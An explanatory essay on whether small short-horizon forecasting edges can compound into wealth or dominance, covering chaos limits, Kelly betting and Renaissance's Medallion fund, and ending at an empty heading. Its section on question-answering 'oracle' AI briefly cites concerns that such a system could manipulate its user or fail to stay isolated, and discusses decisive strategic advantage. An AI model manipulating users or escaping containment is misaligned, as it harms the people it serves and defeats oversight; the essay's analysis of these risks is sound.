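# Can small short-term forecasting edges compound into lasting dominance?

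## What is a short-horizon edge, and why might an advisor not need to see far ahead?

A forecasting edge is the gain someone can expect from predicting an event more accurately than the current odds or market price. A short-horizon edge holds only for events in the near future. For example, a trader might have an edge in predicting a share's price in five minutes, but not in five years. Quantitative trading firms, which use computers to trade by statistical rules, make their money from short-horizon edges. Each gain is tiny, but the firms collect many thousands of them, and some of their owners have become billionaires.

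The same could in principle hold for an advisor, human or machine, whose forecasts are only slightly better than other people's and only over short periods. Whether such an advisor could make its user very rich, or even powerful, matters to the debate about superhuman AI, because one of the main arguments that such an AI would have limited power is that nobody, however clever, can forecast very far ahead.

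### Why distant events resist forecasting

In 1814 the mathematician Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to dispute this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. No instrument measures with perfect precision, so there is always some error in what we know about the present. In a chaotic system even a small error grows exponentially, and after a while the forecast retains almost none of the information that went into it.

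In pinball, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, according to *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, an essay that disputes the larger conclusion. An initial error of one micrometre grows to 39 centimetres after eight hits, which is most of the width of a table. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about four hits.

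If a forecast's error starts at *e*, doubles every *d* days, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches *E*, the forecast stays useful for *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Halving the starting error adds *d* days, however much effort the halving takes. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, and they apply to a superintelligence as much as to a weather bureau.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, whose early computer model of the atmosphere had errors that doubled every five days. The situation may be worse than the rule above implies, because errors at the smallest scales grow fastest. A smaller starting error therefore also grows faster, and the butterfly effect, in its strict sense, is the resulting finite limit on the useful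 range, which better measurement cannot extend.

Researchers still dispute how firm the limit is. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and some skill lasted to 33 days. But the adjustment required knowing the outcome, and it is still unknown whether anyone can find such starting conditions in real time. When they used the same starting conditions in a different model, Pangu-Weather, the gain peaked at 21%, so a good part of the improvement probably came from correcting errors specific to GraphCast.

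AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures, using far less computation. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest this is because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average without inheriting their rapid error growth. Even so, one of the models they trained on real weather data stayed skilful for only 9.1 days.

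If business, politics and war behave at all like this, extra intelligence soon stops improving predictions. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable in principle, though they say it is still unknown how chaotic the brain is as a whole. This seems to limit how useful any advisor can be, including a superhuman one.

### Short forecasts, repeated

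Trading firms have grown rich under that cap with forecasts that reach from seconds to weeks ahead. The most famous of their funds, Renaissance Technologies' Medallion, never needed to know where prices would stand in ten years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that skill helps less and less as the horizon lengthens, and they class picking stocks for next week's return as a short-term task.

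A firm can succeed over a long period using only short forecasts, just as a meteorologist can issue a one-day forecast every morning for a year without ever predicting the weather a year ahead. The firm forecasts, bets, takes the win or the loss, and then looks at the market again before making the next forecast. An error in Monday's forecast does not grow into Tuesday's, because Tuesday's forecast starts from Tuesday's prices.

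Chaining short forecasts together without new observations works badly. Each forecast builds on the last, so the chain has the errors of a long forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time, using each output as the next input. It lost its skill after 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version that takes 24-hour steps. They attributed the drop to the fast-changing detail that hourly steps let in.

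There are other ways around the cap. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration forces it to stand upright, so its position becomes predictable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests asking a trustworthy AI for plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson grant that in simpler chaotic systems the statistics of the motion remain predictable even where the motion does not. This last point comes closest to what a trader relies on, since a trader only has to be right on average. But Heninger and Johnson also warn that in messier systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, which would be a problem for a trader relying on them.

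### The terms, with numbers

All the figures here are invented for illustration.

An edge is the expected gain per bet, as a share of the stake, that comes from forecasting better than the odds imply. For example, a forecaster with a 51% chance of winning a bet at even odds expects to win 51 cents and lose 49 on each dollar staked, which is an edge of 2%. Any single bet is still close to a coin toss. Accuracy alone doesn't give a forecaster an edge. Someone who predicts that the sun will rise is right every day but can't profit from it, because nobody offers odds worth taking.

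The horizon is the time between the forecast and the moment the bet settles. A trader who buys at 10:00 on a forecast of the price at 10:05 has a five-minute horizon.

Compounding means adding each gain to the stake for the next bet. Suppose every round earns a sure 1%. Someone who stakes the same 100 dollars each round and sets the gains aside has 200 dollars after 100 rounds and 1,100 after 1,000. Someone who starts with 100 dollars and adds each gain to the stake has about 270 dollars after 100 rounds and 2.1 million after 1,000. People take the idea seriously because of that growth over many rounds, though real edges include losing bets, which change the totals considerably.

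The rest need a line or two each:

- A basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, so one basis point of 10,000 dollars is 1 dollar.
- Leverage means holding positions larger than one's own capital by borrowing. With 100 dollars of one's own and 400 borrowed, a 1% rise in the position earns 5% on the 100 (before interest), and a 20% fall wipes it out.
- Gross return is the return before the manager's fees, and net return is what investors keep. A fund that earns 20% and takes fees worth 5% of the capital returns 20% gross and 15% net.
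- The Sharpe ratio is the average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the volatility, which is the typical size of the swings around that average. Ten per cent above cash with a volatility of 5% gives a ratio of 2.
- Market impact is the price move against a trader that the trader's own buying or selling causes. If a large order drives the average purchase price from 100 dollars to 100.05, the impact is 5 basis points.
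- Capacity is the amount of capital beyond which a strategy's total profit no longer grows. If yearly profit climbs to 300 million dollars at 1 billion of capital and stays there whatever anyone adds, the capacity is 1 billion.

### Advisors that only answer questions

In AI safety, an "oracle" is a system that answers questions and takes no other action. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles as a way to use a superintelligent system without releasing it, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that an oracle can affect the world only through its user, which leaves the danger that it manipulates the user. One precaution in that paper is to reset the system after every question, so that it cannot build a long campaign of persuasion across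 answers.

The idea is still current. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites as a prominent example the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Scientist AI combines a model that forms theories to explain data with a component that answers questions. The paper expresses doubt that such a capable system would stay isolated.

From here on, a short-horizon advisor means a system that advises without acting and whose forecasts beat others' only over short horizons. These two properties can occur separately. An oracle also only advises, but it may see far ahead, while a trading firm's software may forecast only a few minutes ahead but place the orders itself. Resetting a short-horizon advisor after each answer would make little difference to its user, provided that it still received fresh data, because the winnings compound in the user's account.

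An advisor does lack a trading firm's speed and exclusivity. A forecast that expires in three seconds is useless to a person who has to read it, think, and pick up a phone, so the user needs an automated system that acts almost at once, which leaves little difference between advising and acting. An edge also exists only relative to the price, and if every trader consults the same advisor, the price will soon reflect its forecasts. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* observes that any real system has limited resources, so somebody has to choose which users it serves. For a user who hopes to get rich, that choice may matter as much as the quality of the forecasts.

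### Money, a fortune, dominance

The largest prize in these discussions is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). That paper instead uses a more specific definition, in which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

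*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the first builder of superintelligence to gain a lasting lead. On this view, once AI systems do AI research, a small lead brings the next improvement sooner, so the gap keeps widening. That argument is about compounding the ability to build better AI. A forecaster compounds money, which may not face the same obstacles to growth.

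A short-horizon edge that makes money does not necessarily make a fortune, and a fortune does not necessarily make its owner dominant. A forecaster with an edge of 5 basis points who makes 100 bets a day of 10,000 dollars each can expect to earn 500 dollars a day, or 125,000 over a year of 250 trading days, which is a good living. With stakes a thousand times larger, the same edge would bring in 125 million a year. Another factor of a thousand would bring in 125 billion, which is still only about 0.1% of world economic output. These larger figures assume that somebody will take the other side of the bigger bets at an unchanged price.

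The easiest claim to check is that short edges can make money. Confirming it takes a trading record that is profitable after costs and too long to put down to luck. For the forecaster who wins 51% of even bets, chance typically moves the win rate by half a percentage point over 10,000 bets, so it takes roughly that many to distinguish a one-point advantage from luck. That would take forty years at one bet per trading day, but only about five months at a hundred. A real attraction of short horizons is that the user of an advisor can find out fairly soon whether the advice is any good.

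To judge whether a strategy can build a fortune, we need to know whether its returns hold up as the capital grows, how much of them came from leverage, and whether the profits stayed in the fund or had to be withdrawn. A strategy that earns 70% a year on 1 million dollars, and can use no more than that, pays its owner 700,000 dollars a year for as long as it lasts. Those profits don't compound because they can't be reinvested in the strategy.

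Even an excellent trading record cannot establish dominance. That would require evidence that wealth or better forecasts turn into control over people who do not want to be controlled, and who can copy the method, refuse to trade, or join forces. Governments can tax a trading firm, regulate it, or seize its assets, and knowing next week's prices slightly better than anyone else gives the firm no way to prevent any of this.

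## How does a slight edge add up to a large gain?

Robert Mercer, a computer scientist who helped build Renaissance's trading models, reportedly put the firm's hit rate at 50.75% and added, "You can make billions that way." The quote is second-hand, taken from Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman* (2021), a set of reading notes on Zuckerman's 2019 book about the firm. Profit also depends on how much each trade wins or loses, so it can't be calculated from the hit rate alone.

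A simplified model avoids this problem by assuming that every bet pays even money, has a 50.75% chance of winning, and is independent of the others. The edge is then 1.5%, or an average profit of 1.5 cents per dollar staked.

### Many small bets

Someone who stakes 1 dollar on each of *N* bets expects to gain 0.015 × *N* dollars. Luck also affects the total, but its effect grows more slowly. The variance of a single bet (the average squared distance from its mean) is almost exactly 1, and the variances of independent bets add up, so the variance of the total is about *N*. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread, is the square root of the variance, or about √*N* dollars.

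After 1,000 bets, the expected gain is $15, the spread is $32, and the bettor has about a two in three chance of being ahead. After 10,000 bets, the expected gain is $150, the spread is $100, and the chance of being ahead is about 93%. After 100,000 bets, the expected gain is $1,500, the spread is $316, and the chance of being behind is about one in a million.

Fund managers know this relation as the fundamental law of active management, which Grinold published in 1989. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it as:

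information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is the Sharpe ratio measured against a benchmark, such as a share index, instead of cash. The information coefficient measures skill per forecast as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so it is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect foresight. Breadth is the number of independent bets in the period, usually a year.

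For even-money bets, the information coefficient equals the edge, 0.015, provided the forecaster picks each side about equally often. With 10,000 bets a year, the information ratio is 0.015 × 100, or 1.5. To match that, someone who bets once a week would have to be right about 60% of the time, and someone who bets once a month about 70%. The main arithmetical advantage of short horizons is that a forecaster who looks five minutes ahead can settle far more bets in a year than one who looks a year ahead. But because the information ratio grows with the square root of the number of bets, a forecaster with half the skill needs four times as many bets to reach the same ratio.

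The CFA Institute, which runs exams for investment professionals, teaches a fuller version of the law that includes a "transfer coefficient", a measure of how closely the actual holdings follow the forecasts. An advisor's coefficient depends on the user. If the user ignores some of the advice or can't act on it in time, and the coefficient drops from 1 to 0.5, the information ratio also halves.

### Bets that win and lose together

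Breadth counts only independent bets. A trader might buy 1,000 different shares because each has just fallen and usually bounces back. If the whole market drops that afternoon, most of them will lose together, so they count as far fewer than 1,000 independent bets.

Suppose every pair of bets has the same correlation *r*. Each bet contributes a variance of 1 to the total, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r*, so the variance of the total is *N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). The expected gain is the same as before. Dividing the gain by the new spread gives the ratio that a smaller number of independent bets would have given, namely:

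effective breadth = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

With 10,000 bets and a correlation of 0.01 between them, effective breadth is about 99. The bettor still expects to gain 150 dollars, but the spread is now about 1,000 dollars instead of 100, and the chance of being ahead falls from 93% to 56%. Adding more bets of the same sort barely helps, because effective breadth cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 100. Even a correlation of 0.0001, far too small to notice in ordinary data, cuts the effective breadth of 10,000 bets to about 5,000.

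Real portfolios have a different correlation for every pair of holdings, and some positions offset others. Menchero points out that earlier versions of the law gave no way to determine breadth in such cases. So it's hard to tell how many independent bets a firm is making, even from a full count of its trades.

Skill may also vary from month to month. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* argues that a better estimate of the information ratio is the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation. Suppose the 1.5% edge is an average, and the true edge has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across months. With a million bets a month, the fundamental law gives a monthly ratio of 15, and the bettor should never see a losing month. The corrected ratio is about 1, which means losing roughly one month in six. Making more bets averages out the luck of individual bets but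 doesn't help when the method itself works badly for a month.

### Putting the winnings back

The bettor makes only about 150 dollars from 10,000 one-dollar bets. To make more, the bettor has to raise the stakes as the winnings come in. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), a paper on communication theory, J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much to raise them.

Let *p* be the chance of winning and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance of losing, and let the bettor stake the same fraction *f* of current wealth every time. A win multiplies wealth by (1 + *f*) and a loss multiplies it by (1 − *f*). Multiplication is awkward to average, so Kelly took logarithms, which turn it into addition. Over a long series the share of wins settles at *p*, and the average change per bet in the logarithm of wealth, the growth rate *G*, settles at:

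*G* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*)

The best *f* is where the slope of this formula is zero, which happens when *p*/(1 + *f*) = *q*/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives the Kelly fraction, *p* − *q*, or 2*p* − 1. For even-money bets it equals the edge, so a bettor who wins 50.75% of the time should stake 1.5% of current wealth on each bet.

For small stakes, ln(1 + *f*) is close to *f* − *f*²/2 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* − *f*²/2. The growth rate then simplifies to:

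*G* ≈ (2*p* − 1)*f* − *f*²/2

The first term is the edge times the stake. The second is a penalty for volatility, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. Someone who loses 10% and then gains 10% ends up 1% down. At the Kelly fraction, the growth rate is (2*p* − 1)²/2, which in the example is about 0.0001125 per bet. At that rate, wealth doubles about every 6,200 bets (ln 2 ÷ 0.0001125).

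At one bet per trading day, that is one doubling in 25 years. At 100 a day it is about four doublings a year, which turns 100 dollars into roughly 1,700. At 1,000 a day the 100 dollars would become some 160 trillion within a year, which is more than the world economy produces in that time, and nobody has come near it. *A life's rich tapestry*, in The Economist, reports that Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees, which would take only about 4,500 such bets a year, or 18 per trading day. So a shortage of bets probably isn't what limits a computerised trading firm, and some of the model's assumptions must fail in practice.

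The formula holds only if someone will always take the other side at the same odds, however large the stake, and the bets settle one after another. Staking 1.5% of wealth on each of 100 bets that settle at the same moment would commit 150% of wealth, which requires leverage, and the formula would no longer apply as it stands. Short horizons also help here, because money that comes back within minutes is available for the next bet.

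Kelly said his theory requires that the bettor can reinvest profits and vary the stakes. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should pick the bet with the highest expected gain each week, because his winnings can't compound. A fund that has to pay out its profits every year is in a similar position.

Because growth depends on the square of the edge, small costs reduce it sharply. If a commission of 1% of the stake cuts the edge from 1.5% to 0.5%, the expected gain on a fixed stake falls to a third, but the best possible growth rate falls to a ninth. Doubling the bankroll then takes about 55,000 bets.

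### One bit of information, one doubling

Kelly was mainly interested in what information is worth. He imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams over a private wire before the bookmaker hears them. If the wire is perfect, the gambler bets everything he has and doubles his money on every game. Each result is one bit of information, the amount that settles a question with two equally likely answers.

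If the wire is noisy and reports the right winner only with probability *p*, it carries less than one bit per game. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already shown how to calculate the amount:

*R* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*

Kelly proved that the gambler's highest possible growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, equals *R*, the information rate in bits per bet. A forecaster who is right 50.75% of the time supplies about 0.00016 bits per bet. At that rate, the gambler's money takes around 6,200 bets to double.

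The result also holds when the odds don't match the true chances, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. The gambler's wealth can then grow even without the wire, and the wire adds exactly *R* to the growth rate. In Kelly's setting, an advisor can therefore raise its user's growth rate by at most the information its advice contains about the outcomes, however the user bets.

### Staking too much

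The simplified growth formula is a parabola that starts at zero when the stake is zero, peaks at the Kelly fraction, and returns to zero at twice that fraction. A bettor with a 1.5% edge who stakes 3% of wealth each time therefore has a long-run growth rate of about zero, even though every bet is favourable. With a 4.5% stake, the bettor's wealth typically halves about every 2,050 bets.

These are the results for someone who starts with 100 dollars and makes 10,000 bets at 50.75%:

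| Share of wealth staked | Typical (median) result | Average result | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (half Kelly) | $230 | $310 | 87% |
| 1.5% (Kelly) | $310 | $950 | 77% |
| 3% (twice Kelly) | $100 | $9,000 | 50% |
| 4.5% (three times Kelly) | $3 | $85,000 | 23% |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky bettors pull it up, but the typical bettor's result gets worse as the stake rises beyond the Kelly fraction. Someone who stakes everything ten times in a row has an expected gain of 16% but only roughly a 1 in 900 chance of having any money left. Kelly noted that staking everything maximises the expected value of the gambler's capital, but that a gambler who keeps doing it will go broke with probability one.

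Compounding at the full Kelly fraction is also less safe than flat stakes, which left the bettor ahead 93% of the time after the same number of bets. Many investors therefore stake only a fixed part of the Kelly fraction. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) models blackjack card counting as even-money bets won 51% of the time. A player who stakes the full Kelly fraction has a 67% chance of doubling the starting money before losing half of it. Halving the stakes raises that chance to 89% and keeps 75% of the growth rate.

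Even a bettor with a very large edge can lose almost everything. Ziemba describes a simulation in which a bettor makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%, at odds between even money and 5 to 1. Across 1,000 runs at the full Kelly fraction, the median bettor turned 1,000 dollars into about 17,000, and 166 bettors finished with more than 100 times their starting money. But 13% made no profit, and the unluckiest was left with 18 dollars, a loss of 98%. At half Kelly, fewer than 5% made no profit, but only one bettor multiplied the money a hundredfold.

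### Is the fastest growth what everyone should want?

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to Kelly's rule for decades. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (Samuelson, 1971, reprinted 2011), he agreed that someone who maximises growth is virtually certain to end up richer over a long enough series than someone who follows a different rule, but he denied that everyone should therefore maximise growth. He repeated the point in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), a paper written in words of one syllable, where he conceded that the growth-maximiser would probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

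The objection rests on utility, the value that a person places on each level of wealth. Kelly's rule is ideal for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally, whether from 1,000 dollars to 2,000 or from 1 million to 2 million. Other people are more cautious or more daring. In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson illustrated this with three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, who can buy a share that is equally likely to quadruple or to lose three quarters of its value. Dick values every doubling equally and invests half his wealth each time. Harriet is more cautious and invests two ninths of hers. Tom, the most daring, invests everything.

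If they repeat this many times, Dick's money typically grows by 25% a round, Harriet's by 18%, and Tom's not at all. However many rounds they play, Harriet and Tom would each be worse off by their own standards if they copied Dick, because Harriet minds the bad outcomes more than he does and Tom cares more about the small chance of an enormous fortune. Ross (1999) recounts a related argument about a colleague of Samuelson's who turned down a single favourable bet but said he would accept a hundred of them. Samuelson proved that anyone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth should also refuse the whole series.

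Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are correct and uses the 98% loss to illustrate one of them, but he draws on work by the economist Harry Markowitz to argue that the rule is still useful. With probability one, the growth-maximiser eventually gets ahead of an investor with any other fixed portfolio that grows more slowly, and stays ahead. Markowitz thinks it fair to call this doing better in the long run, though he adds that it doesn't settle what an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should do. If people value the growth rate they achieve rather than their final wealth, Kelly's rule is the best one over a long enough series.

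The dispute matters less for someone like Harriet, who can stake less than the Kelly fraction and accept slower growth. Staking more is harder to defend because it brings larger swings and, almost surely, no faster growth in the long run. It suits only people who would accept probable ruin for a remote chance of immense wealth, which might include someone who wants to dominate others. But the mathematician Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that, as the target wealth rises, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's rule.

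### When the edge is only an estimate

Unlike the bettor so far, a real forecaster has to estimate the edge from past results. With 10,000 bets, the estimated hit rate is typically off by about half a percentage point, so a record of 50.75% could easily come from a true rate of 50.25%, an edge of only 0.5%. A 1.5% stake would then be three times the Kelly fraction, and the bettor's wealth would shrink. Half that stake would still produce slow growth. If the true rate is instead 51.25%, a 1.5% stake is below the Kelly fraction but still captures 84% of the best possible growth rate.

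Estimates of an edge tend to be too high, because people bet on whatever worked best in past data, and some of it worked by luck. If a firm tests 1,000 worthless rules on 10,000 past bets each, about 67 of them will show a hit rate of 50.75% or better. This bias justifies smaller stakes, even for someone who cares only about average growth. Uncertainty alone isn't quite enough to justify them for that person, because growth at a given stake changes linearly with the edge, so errors that are equally likely in both directions cancel out.

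Ziemba and MacLean (2011), in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, warn that Kelly's rule is very sensitive to errors in the estimated average return, and that such errors can lead to bankruptcy. Their example is the investor Mohnish Pabrai, who saw an opportunity with an 80% chance of at least doubling his money within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even, and a 1% chance of losing everything. Kelly's rule would have had him invest 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested 10%. Ziemba and MacLean think a stake well below 97.5% was appropriate, partly because he might have misjudged the probabilities and partly because he had other uses for the money.

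## What have trading firms achieved with short-horizon edges?

James Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded Renaissance Technologies in 1982, and the firm started its Medallion fund in 1988. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at UCLA, analysed the fund's results up to 2018 in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2019). The title refers to the theory that nobody can reliably beat the market. Cornell told the magazine Institutional Investor that he had never seen anything like Medallion's results in a career of reading about investment performance (*Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*).

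### Medallion's record

Between 1988 and 2018 Medallion's returns averaged 66.1% a year gross and 39.2% net. It never had a losing year before fees. Its worst year was 1989, when it gained 1% gross and lost 4% net. According to a summary of Cornell's paper by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the gross figures are after trading costs and exclude only the manager's fees. Yearly returns varied widely, though mostly in the size of the gains, with a standard deviation of 31.7 percentage points gross and 20.3 net, according to the same summary.

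Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion at the start of 1988, with all gains before fees reinvested, would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, compared with about $2,000 if invested in large American companies. He also calculated that an investor who always knew whether American shares would beat cash in the coming month, but nothing else about the future, would have ended up with about $331,000, less than a thousandth of Medallion's total. Leverage explains part of the gap, since this hypothetical investor never borrows. The investor also makes only 372 decisions in 31 years, while Renaissance's funds made more than 100,000 trades a day, according to US Senate testimony by a tax expert at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group.

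Most of those trades had short horizons. In his book on the firm, Zuckerman reports that Medallion typically held a position for anywhere from a day or two to a week or two. It also made faster trades, often to hedge or to build up a position gradually.

By a rough calculation, Medallion's profit on each position was probably thin. Zuckerman says that in the early 2000s the fund had about $5 billion of its own money and more than $60 billion of positions. It earned a gross return of about 50% in those years, which comes to $2.5 billion, or roughly 4% of the positions. If the average position lasted a week, the fund replaced its portfolio about 50 times a year and earned around 8 basis points each time. If the average was two days, it earned about 3 basis points, and if it was two weeks, about 17.

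The fund's early history suggests that the shorter horizon helped, though the evidence is weak. In the fund's first year and a half, the mathematician James Ax ran the trading and relied heavily on slower trends. By the spring of 1989 the fund had fallen almost 30% from its peak, and Simons stopped the trading. Elwyn Berlekamp, a mathematician who had worked with Kelly at Bell Labs, took over and rebuilt the system around shorter trades. According to Zuckerman, the typical holding period fell from as much as a week and a half to about a day and a half. The fund gained 55% net in 1990. But Berlekamp's team changed other parts of the models at the same time, and one bad year followed by one good year could easily be chance.

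### Why nobody earned $398.7 million on $100

The $398.7 million is hypothetical. Medallion began with about $20 million, which at Cornell's growth rate would have become about $80 trillion by 2018, close to world GDP that year. Zuckerman puts the fund's actual trading profits over the period at about $104.5 billion, roughly 1/760 of that hypothetical total.

The main reason is that Renaissance limits the fund's size, to about $10 billion in the 2010s, because larger positions would earn less per dollar. It pays out the profits above that limit. From 2010 to 2018 Medallion made between about $6 billion and $9 billion a year before fees, with no strong upward trend. So the fund compounded while it was small, and afterwards it was like Kelly's gambler who can't reinvest his winnings. Its owners could invest their payouts elsewhere, but those other investments don't return 66% a year.

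Fees also greatly reduced investors' returns. Medallion at first charged 5% of capital and 20% of profits, and from 2002 it charged 5% and 44%. In 2018 it earned 76.4% before fees. The 5% charge left 71.4%, and the firm took 44% of that, so investors kept 40%. Compounded at Zuckerman's yearly net returns, $100 would have grown to about $2 million over the 31 years, one two-hundredth of the gross figure.

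Hardly any outsider could have earned even that. Renaissance stopped taking new outside money for Medallion in 1993 and had returned the last of it by 2005, leaving only employees, former employees and people close to them in the fund. Rekenthaler (2020), in the Morningstar column *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, looked for a way to invest and found only job advertisements. Since the same people largely own both the firm and the fund, most of the fees they pay as investors return to them as owners. The gross return is therefore the better measure of the edge and of what it was worth to them as a group.

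### Borrowed money

Medallion could not have earned 66% a year on returns of 4% per dollar of positions without a great deal of leverage. In 2014 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described how the fund got much of it, in *Abuse of Structured Financial Products*. Deutsche Bank and Barclays had sold Renaissance a series of contracts known as basket options. They worked roughly like this:

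1. A bank opened a trading account in its own name. For every dollar Medallion paid in, the bank added about nine.
2. The bank gave Medallion an option on the account. Medallion's dollar was the price of the option, and the option's value rose and fell with the account's profits.
3. The bank hired Renaissance to manage the account, and Renaissance's computers traded in it all day.
4. More than a year later Medallion exercised the option and collected the profits.

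In an ordinary brokerage account, American rules would have let Medallion borrow only about one dollar to buy shares for each dollar of its own. The option also limited the fund's loss to the price it had paid, so even with ten-to-one leverage, a crash in one of these accounts could not ruin the rest of the fund.

Medallion also had a tax advantage. The United States taxes gains on assets held for over a year at a lower rate. Medallion's traders held most shares for days, but the fund held each option for more than a year, so its investors reported the profits as long-term gains. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a fund returns 40% a year after fees. If the gains are taxed each year at 40%, the investor keeps a 24% return, and $100 grows to about $860 in ten years. At a 20% tax rate, the investor keeps 32% and ends up with about $1,600. Such taxes fall hardest on short-horizon trading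 because the trader realises gains straight away and can't defer the tax.

The Senate investigators estimated that Renaissance made about $34 billion in profits from the options and avoided roughly $6.8 billion in tax. The Internal Revenue Service contested the arrangement for years before the two sides settled in September 2021. Current and former executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties, possibly the largest tax settlement in history, according to Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay*. Simons paid a further $670 million.

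Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder to pay IRS billions in back taxes* adds that Medallion's other investors had to pay 80% of the extra tax, with interest. Peter Brown, the chief executive, told them that the board had settled because a court might have imposed harsher terms. Cornell's returns are calculated before investors' own taxes, so they don't reflect these payments.

### How far to trust the figures

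Renaissance has never published Medallion's accounts. Zuckerman's book made the yearly returns public, and Cornell used those figures. According to a review of the book for the CFA Institute, Zuckerman overcame the firm's secrecy through persistence and good timing, as some of Simons's early collaborators were old and more willing to talk. The review gives the average gross return as 69%, while Cornell gives 66%. The fund's size, its holding periods and the $60 billion of positions also come from the book, as does the 50.75% hit rate attributed to Mercer.

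Rekenthaler found a separate figure on Wikipedia, an average return of 71.8% a year before fees from 1994 to 2014. The yearly returns Zuckerman reports average about 71% over the same period. This match is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate, since both sets may come from the same people.

The tax dispute provides much better evidence of Medallion's profits. Senate investigators could demand the banks' own records of the accounts, and they found tens of billions of dollars in profits. People are also unlikely to pay billions in back taxes on gains that never happened. So Medallion certainly made an enormous amount of money, though whether it averaged 63% or 69% is less certain and less important.

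### Renaissance's slower funds

Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, starting with the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund in 2005. These funds hold shares much longer than Medallion does, use less leverage, and can manage far more money. At the 2005 launch, Renaissance suggested that the Institutional Equities Fund might manage as much as $100 billion.

Renaissance's three outside funds have done much worse than Medallion, most noticeably in 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets. By 17 April, each had lost between 7% and 9% for the year and was 17 to 19 percentage points behind Medallion, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020). That implies a gain of about 10% for Medallion. By the end of the year, Medallion had reportedly gained 76%, while the outside funds had lost about a fifth to a third. Bloomberg reported that Renaissance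 told its clients the funds had too little protection when the market collapsed in March and too much when it recovered.

Recent results are better. The Institutional Equities fund gained 9.2% in July 2026, which more than made up for six months of losses and left it up 4.5% for the year, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). By the end of October, it was up 12.3% for the year and the smaller Institutional Diversified Alpha fund was up 22.4%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, which cites Bloomberg. The Institutional Equities fund gained 6% in October alone, a bad month for most hedge funds. All these numbers come from unnamed people close to the firm.

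The two kinds of fund share a company, many researchers and similar data, and Cornell called the gap between them in 2020 "really surprising". Medallion trades on a shorter horizon, but the funds differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of horizon. At their peak, the outside funds managed several times as much money as Medallion, and large positions are harder to trade profitably at any horizon. The Institutional Equities fund also owns more shares than it bets against, so it falls with the market in a way that Medallion doesn't.

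Fees cannot explain the gap, because Medallion charges far more and its investors still end up ahead. Leverage can explain a lot of it. Per dollar of positions, Medallion earned 4% a year in the early 2000s, less than the Institutional Equities fund earned in the first ten months of 2026. Much of that fund's return comes from owning shares while the market rises, so the comparison favors the fund. Medallion's positions earned little but did so very steadily, and banks will lend a great deal against steady profits.

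The short horizon probably matters mainly because it allows greater breadth, which makes the results steadier. The contrast between the funds supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. It shows fairly clearly, though, that talented people with excellent data don't get Medallion's returns on everything they try.

### Making markets

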